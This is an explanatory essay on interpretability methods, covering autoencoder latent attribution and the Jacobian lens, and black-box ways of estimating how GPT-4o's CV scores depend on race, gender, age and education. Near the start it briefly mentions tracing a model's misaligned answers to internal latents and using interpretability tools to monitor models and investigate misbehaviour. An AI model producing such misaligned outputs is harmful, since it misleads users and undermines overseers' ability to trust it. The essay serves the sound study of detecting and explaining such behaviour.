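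Misalignment is a category in a grader's instructions, and a model may not have a single variable that fully captures it. The top latents in OpenAI's first case study represented several concepts, including outrage, murder and fraud, and an analyst had to recognise what they had in common.

### How far current tools find the variable

In practice, the autoencoder may also miss a feature that the network computes. Sharkey and colleagues say that, more often than not, no small set of latents captures the concept a user needs. For instance, autoencoders trained on general text usually have no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat transcripts do. A low score for every latent is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a feature.

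The parts of a model's activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct also matter. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with a reconstruction from 16 million latents, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Marks and colleagues include the unreconstructed part in the calculation as error variables. Attribution can score these variables, but nobody knows what they represent.

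An analyst might do without autoencoders if individual neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most now are. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to models with unpublished designs. If Cammarata is right, gradients could score neurons directly, which would remove the autoencoder's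 reconstruction error but would not supply variables that the network doesn't compute.

The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, reads out which concepts a middle layer represents. It does this by averaging the derivatives of later activations with respect to earlier ones over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average. They grouped similar activations, averaged the derivatives within each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor readings. They also used relevance propagation in the backward pass. The improved lens was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as a fact that the model needs but doesn't write down.

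Anthropic has also begun to translate activations into ordinary sentences. One reason, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". A sentence is easier to read than a list of latents, but it only describes the activations. Researchers still need a gradient or an intervention to find out whether the model used what the sentence describes.

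On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Another is the growing need to find out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, the kind of question Dupre la Tour and Mossing asked. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

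According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translation into text works well enough that Anthropic uses it to monitor its models. The team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence. For latent attribution, this means an analyst can often find a variable that matters to a behaviour, but can't count on finding one for a feature chosen in advance.

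## Screening CVs with GPT-4o: explaining a model without its gradients

Dupre la Tour and Mossing could trace a bad answer to latents because OpenAI has the weights of its own models. An employer who uses GPT-4o to grade job applications sees only the grades. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a user can find out. They asked GPT-4o to score CV-style personal statements as 0, 1 or 2, with 2 for an outstanding candidate, and compared methods for estimating how much the score depended on eight concepts, including race, gender, age and education.

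None of the methods that could run on GPT-4o uses its gradient. Each finds or writes a second CV that differs from the first in one concept, then compares GPT-4o's outputs for the two CVs, as the causal concept effect does.

### What queries can and can't recover

Some methods for "black-box" models need more than queries. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, learn a few adjustable factors that change a picture, such as one that turns a 3 into an 8, and look for those that change the classifier's output. Their method needs the probability of each class and its gradient, so it wouldn't work on GPT-4o. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use "black box" only for models that return just text, and "grey box" for models that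 also return the probabilities of their words.

If the inputs and outputs are numbers, the user can still estimate the gradient by nudging each input in turn by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 in input $i$ and 0 in every other input. This takes one query per input, plus one for the starting point, so a credit form with 20 numbers needs 21 queries.

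A user who already knows which edit to make needs only two queries, however many inputs there are. This is true even for Concept Gradient at the input layer, which measures the change in output along the direction $\nabla g / \|\nabla g\|^2$. That direction depends only on the user's own concept $g$, so the user can compute it without seeing inside $f$. In the earlier example with $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $g = x_1 + x_2$, raising both inputs by 0.005 raises $f$ by 0.02 and $g$ by 0.01. Dividing the first change by the second gives the same score of 2.

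Text can't be changed in such small steps. Someone with the weights can move a model's word vectors slightly, but GPT-4o's users can only replace, add or delete whole words, and even one word may be a large change in the model's input.

If the service returns only text, the user also can't see how the probability of a score changes, only whether the score itself does. If the service picks its answers partly at random, the user can estimate the probability by repeating the request and counting the answers, but this is slow. When the probability of a given score is near one half for both CVs, the standard error of the difference after $n$ requests for each is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$, so it takes 5,000 requests per CV to bring the error down to 0.01. Averaging over many different CVs is usually a better use of the same requests.

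### Training a model to imitate the model

Another option is to explain a surrogate, an imitation of the model like the one Baehrens and colleagues trained for their irises. Rezaee and colleagues built a surrogate for language models that works on sentences. They first train a network to give each prompt-response pair a number, called its energy, which should be low for real pairs from the target model and high for false ones. Some false pairs contain responses by people or other models, and others join part of a prompt to part of a response from a different conversation. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that have the lowest energy when paired with a chosen response sentence.

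The mismatched pairs were essential. In a test with 500 examples written by Gemini, the network had to choose between the prompt sentence that led to a response and a distractor on the same topic. It chose correctly in 57 per cent of cases when its only false pairs in training used other writers' responses, and in 95 per cent when it was trained on both kinds of false pair.

Collecting the surrogate's training data took 20,000 queries to the target model, and explaining a new prompt requires no further queries. LIME, as Rezaee and colleagues adapted it for comparison, requires 1,000 queries per prompt, so the surrogate takes fewer queries in total for more than 20 prompts.

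The method is slightly less accurate than LIME. Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts, then ran the models again, once with only the facts the method chose and once with only the rest. They scored how well each new biography supported a sentence from the original, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the second score from the first. The gap was 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.228 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.131 and 0.250 for LIME. On Gemma, a gradient method with full access to the model had a gap of only 0.160, while asking the model which facts mattered gave 0.289. Random choices had negative gaps, but they are an easy baseline to beat because they contained few facts, which left nearly all the facts for the second run.

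Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. The surrogate learns which prompt sentences occur with which response sentences, so it could credit a sentence that had no effect on the target model's response, much as an observational Shapley value credits body mass index. A single-digit response also gives the surrogate little information. Finally, the method scores individual sentences, but an applicant's gender or class may show in many sentences at once.

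### CVs from a known causal model

Testing an explanation of a concept requires the concept's true effect, which real CVs don't provide. Toker and colleagues therefore invented small artificial populations, each with formulas that determine how one concept affects another. They made three datasets, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

- interviews between nurses and a personnel department, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work;
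- posts to a medical forum, from which it chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza;
- personal statements by job applicants, which it scores for quality.

GPT-4o wrote every text from a list of concept values. It also received a persona, such as a few facts about the nurse's career, and a template, to make the texts varied and realistic. The CV templates came from real personal statements.

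To change a concept, they keep the random numbers behind the original example, set the concept to its new value and recompute everything that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again with the same persona and template. They turn off random sampling of words so that random variation in wording doesn't add to the difference.

One of their nurses is an African American man called James who works in psychiatry. The formula for the department is

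$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

where $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for race, and $\varepsilon$ is random. An African American nurse has $R = 0$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, the formula gives 1.7 for James, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. For a woman with the same random number it gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. The second interview therefore has a new gender and a new department, and any resulting change in a model's prediction counts as the effect of gender.

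Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three small models (DeBERTa, T5 and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5) on the artificial data and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without further training. The reference for each explanation is the change in the model's probability for each class between the two texts.

They evaluated the methods in two ways. One is the error distance, which averages three measures of how far an estimated effect is from the true one. Suppose a better education changes the probabilities of the scores 0, 1 and 2 by (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), and a method estimates (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). The straight-line distance between the two is 0.28, the difference in their lengths is 0.13, and the cosine distance, which depends only on direction, is 0.35. The error distance is therefore 0.25, and it would be 0 for a perfect estimate.

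The other score, order-faithfulness, measures whether a method ranks two changes correctly. Suppose a change of race has a true effect of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and the method estimates no effect. Subtracting the effect of race from that of education gives (−0.2, 0.05, 0.15) for the true effects and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2) for the estimates. Two of the three signs match, so the method scores 0.67 out of 1.

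### Matching against rewriting

The simplest way to explain a score without gradients is to have another language model rewrite the CV with a different value of the concept. Toker and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the rewriting. The alternative is matching, which means searching a pool of existing texts for those that have the new value and otherwise most resemble the original. They averaged the results from the best three matches.

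Matching methods differ in how they measure resemblance. One compares sentence embeddings from a general-purpose encoder. Another predicts the value of every concept from the text and compares those predictions. The most successful uses the activations of an encoder fine-tuned to predict the label, for example the applicant's quality. The table gives error distance, then order-faithfulness. The last column applies order-faithfulness to a ranking of the eight CV concepts by overall importance.

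| Method | All models and datasets | GPT-4o on CVs | GPT-4o on CVs: ranking of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Matching, predicted concepts | 0.44 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Matching, general encoder | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Rewriting by Gemini | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.75 |

On average, the fine-tuned encoder did much better than the other methods, but the result for GPT-4o on CVs is much less clear. Rewriting had the lowest error distance and the worst order-faithfulness, though not by much. The fine-tuned encoder was the worst at ranking the eight concepts. It put 18 of the 28 possible pairs in the right order, while rewriting got 21 right and the other two methods each got 22.

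The encoder's average error distance is low partly because one of the five models it was used to explain is, like the encoder, a DeBERTa network trained to predict the label. The error distance was 0.16 for that model, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.48 for GPT-4o. An encoder that resembles the model being explained will tend to find texts that the model treats alike, but someone explaining GPT-4o has no such encoder.

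The score of 0.49 for rewriting is close to chance, but ties probably lower it. If neither of two edits changes the output, the estimated difference is zero, which has the wrong sign whenever the true difference isn't zero. This would explain why rewriting scored only 0.10 for Llama on the medical posts, far below chance.

The benchmark also included two methods that need access to a model's internals, so they could not run on GPT-4o. One removes from the activations everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept, then measures the change in output. The other computes Shapley values for concept activation vectors. Toker and colleagues ran both methods only on the three models they had fine-tuned. They ran the first only on the medical posts, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning.

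Access to the internals didn't help. Removing concepts gave an error distance of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46. The concept vectors ranked concepts correctly in 33 to 45 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset, which is worse than guessing. The benchmark didn't include integrated gradients or Concept Gradient, so the results provide little evidence about gradients in general, but they show that GPT-4o's users lose very little by not having concept vectors.

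### GPT-4o's sensitivity to race, gender and age

The pairs of CVs also show how GPT-4o itself responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three scores, then average over examples. If 0.2 of probability moves from one score to another, the sum is 0.4. The largest possible sum is 2. They compare the average with the concept's effect on the artificial label, which the formulas determine.

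| Concept | GPT-4o | DeBERTa, trained on the data | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Education | 0.68 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Race | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Age | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Volunteering | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Certificates | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Gender | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is markedly less sensitive to race, gender and age, probably because OpenAI trained it to be. Their own figures make this doubtful. GPT-4o was also less sensitive than DeBERTa to education, volunteering and certificates, which no developer would want it to ignore, and it responded more to race than to any concept except experience and education. On the nurse interviews, its sensitivity to race was 0.72, the highest of the five models and well above race's effect on the label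 (0.48). A simpler explanation for the low figures on CVs is that GPT-4o was not trained on the artificial data and so did not learn to reproduce its formulas.

The prompt told GPT-4o that the statements contained professional and demographic information, including gender, age and race, and asked it to use both. Its sensitivity of 0.42 to race is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat applicants if an employer gave it different instructions.

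### Why rewriting did better on restaurant reviews

An earlier benchmark, *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), had favoured rewriting. People edited 2,299 restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise), which produced a collection of 15,089 texts. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become a review with a friendly waiter. *CEBaB* used the change in a model's predicted star rating between the two reviews as the true effect of the edited concept. For one model, turning bad food into good food raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human readers' ratings.

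Abraham and colleagues found that a crude form of matching, which picks any review with the right concept values, did better than almost every published method they tried, including concept activation vectors. The comparison put concept activation vectors at a slight disadvantage, because that method was not given the value the concept was changing to. One of the few methods to equal matching on any measure was a surrogate model, a logistic regression that predicts the original model's output from the four concepts.

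In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) then had ChatGPT rewrite the same reviews. With a few examples in the prompt, its edits gave an average error distance of 0.30 over five models. The best of the matching methods gave 0.52, and picking a random review with the right value of the changed concept gave 0.66. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster, but its accuracy depends heavily on the pool, and its error fell to 0.09 when they added the human edits.

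Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark defines the truth. In the restaurant reviews, the reference is a person's edit, and a language model prompted to edit a short review makes much the same edit. A good score may therefore show only that the model edits as people do. In the artificial data, the reference follows the formulas, which Gemini has no access to.

This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the new reference is better for every user. Nobody who read James's interview could guess that making him a woman should also change his department to intensive care. Matching has an advantage here, because its pool comes from the same artificial population, where women already work in the departments that the formula assigns them. A newer language model than Gemini 1.5 Pro would write better edits, but it would have no more information about the formulas.

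### What else changes in an edit

Gat and colleagues also prove that comparing a text with its edited version always ranks the effects of concepts correctly on average, provided that the model's average output on the edited texts equals its average output under a real intervention. This assumption may fail. They also prove that any method that uses only observed data can rank the effects incorrectly. Their proof adds a hidden confounder that leaves the observed texts unchanged but reverses the order of the true effects. A method that uses only the texts gives the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

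Suppose a grader adds 0.10 to an applicant's score for a doctorate and 0.001 for every word in the CV. Adding a 20-word sentence about a doctorate raises the score by 0.12, and the comparison attributes all of it to the doctorate. A user can check for this by adding a sentence of the same length about something irrelevant. That raises the score by 0.02, and subtracting it leaves the correct 0.10. The user would need to try several irrelevant sentences to be sure, because any one of them may have an effect of its own. Goyal and colleagues applied the same logic when they tested a meaningless label.

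Human edits have this problem as well. In the restaurant reviews, 99 per cent of the edits achieved the intended change, according to a majority of five readers. But when Abraham and colleagues measured how much of the text had changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores peaked at about 0.28 and 0.77, so many editors had rewritten most of the review. GPT-4o also doesn't always write what the formulas require. Readers found 98 per cent of the intended concept values in the nurse interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 85 per cent in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive details more heavily. If so, some of the CV pairs in the benchmark may not differ in the concept they are supposed to test.

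A stricter procedure checks each edit and discards the bad ones. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time. After each edit, the model lists the concepts it finds in the new text. They keep the edit only if the intended concept changed as planned and no more than one or two others changed with it. Otherwise the model is told what went wrong and gets up to five more attempts. They use the resulting chains of texts to work out which concepts affect each other and the model's answer. They applied the method to the medical posts from the artificial data, among other tasks.

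The check covers only the concepts on the list. In one example, a patient reports a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the edit should remove the sensitivity to light. The new text, "I feel a strong headache since this morning," no longer mentions light, but it adds the time of onset. If that isn't on the list, the edit passes. Small unintended changes can also build up along a chain of edits, so it is safer to compare each text with the one before it than with the original.

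### Whether to fix a concept's consequences

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues deliberately allow one or two extra changes, because some concepts naturally change together. In the artificial CVs, changing gender also changes education and work experience. The user has to decide whether these should change too, as with the grey hair and glasses on the older face.

Suppose a grader ignores gender and adds 0.1 to the score for each level of experience, and suppose that in the artificial population James would have one more level than the woman he is compared with. The effect of gender on the score is 0 if experience is held fixed and 0.1 if experience changes with gender. Statisticians call these the direct effect and the total effect, and both are correct. An applicant who asks whether the same CV would have scored higher with a man's name on it wants the direct effect. The total effect shows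 how the grader passes on differences between men and women that arose before anyone applied, and measuring it requires knowing those differences.

Gat and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They prompt the language model to keep fixed anything that influences both the concept and the text, and to let the concept's consequences vary. To measure a direct effect, the user adds those consequences to the list of things to keep fixed.

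The reference in the artificial data is a total effect, which helps to explain how different prompts performed. Toker and colleagues compared four of them on CVs, using their three fine-tuned models. The prompt that told Gemini to leave every other aspect unchanged did worst, with an error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. The best result, 0.54 and 0.58, came from a prompt that listed all the concepts and allowed Gemini to adjust any that were linked to the changed one. (They label this prompt "Fix All", which is the opposite of what it asks for. For their main experiments they used a third prompt, which they describe as the best although it scored 0.57 and 0.54.)

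GPT-4o's sensitivity of 0.21 to gender is also a total effect. In these data, gender affects the label only through other concepts, such as education and experience, and GPT-4o's response to gender may come entirely through them too. An employer therefore can't learn from the benchmark whether GPT-4o would treat a man and a woman with the same qualifications differently, or whether rewriting would be a good way to find out. Researchers could use the artificial population to answer both questions with a small change to the procedure. They would change the applicant's gender, leave the other seven concepts as they were, and have GPT-4o write the statement again.
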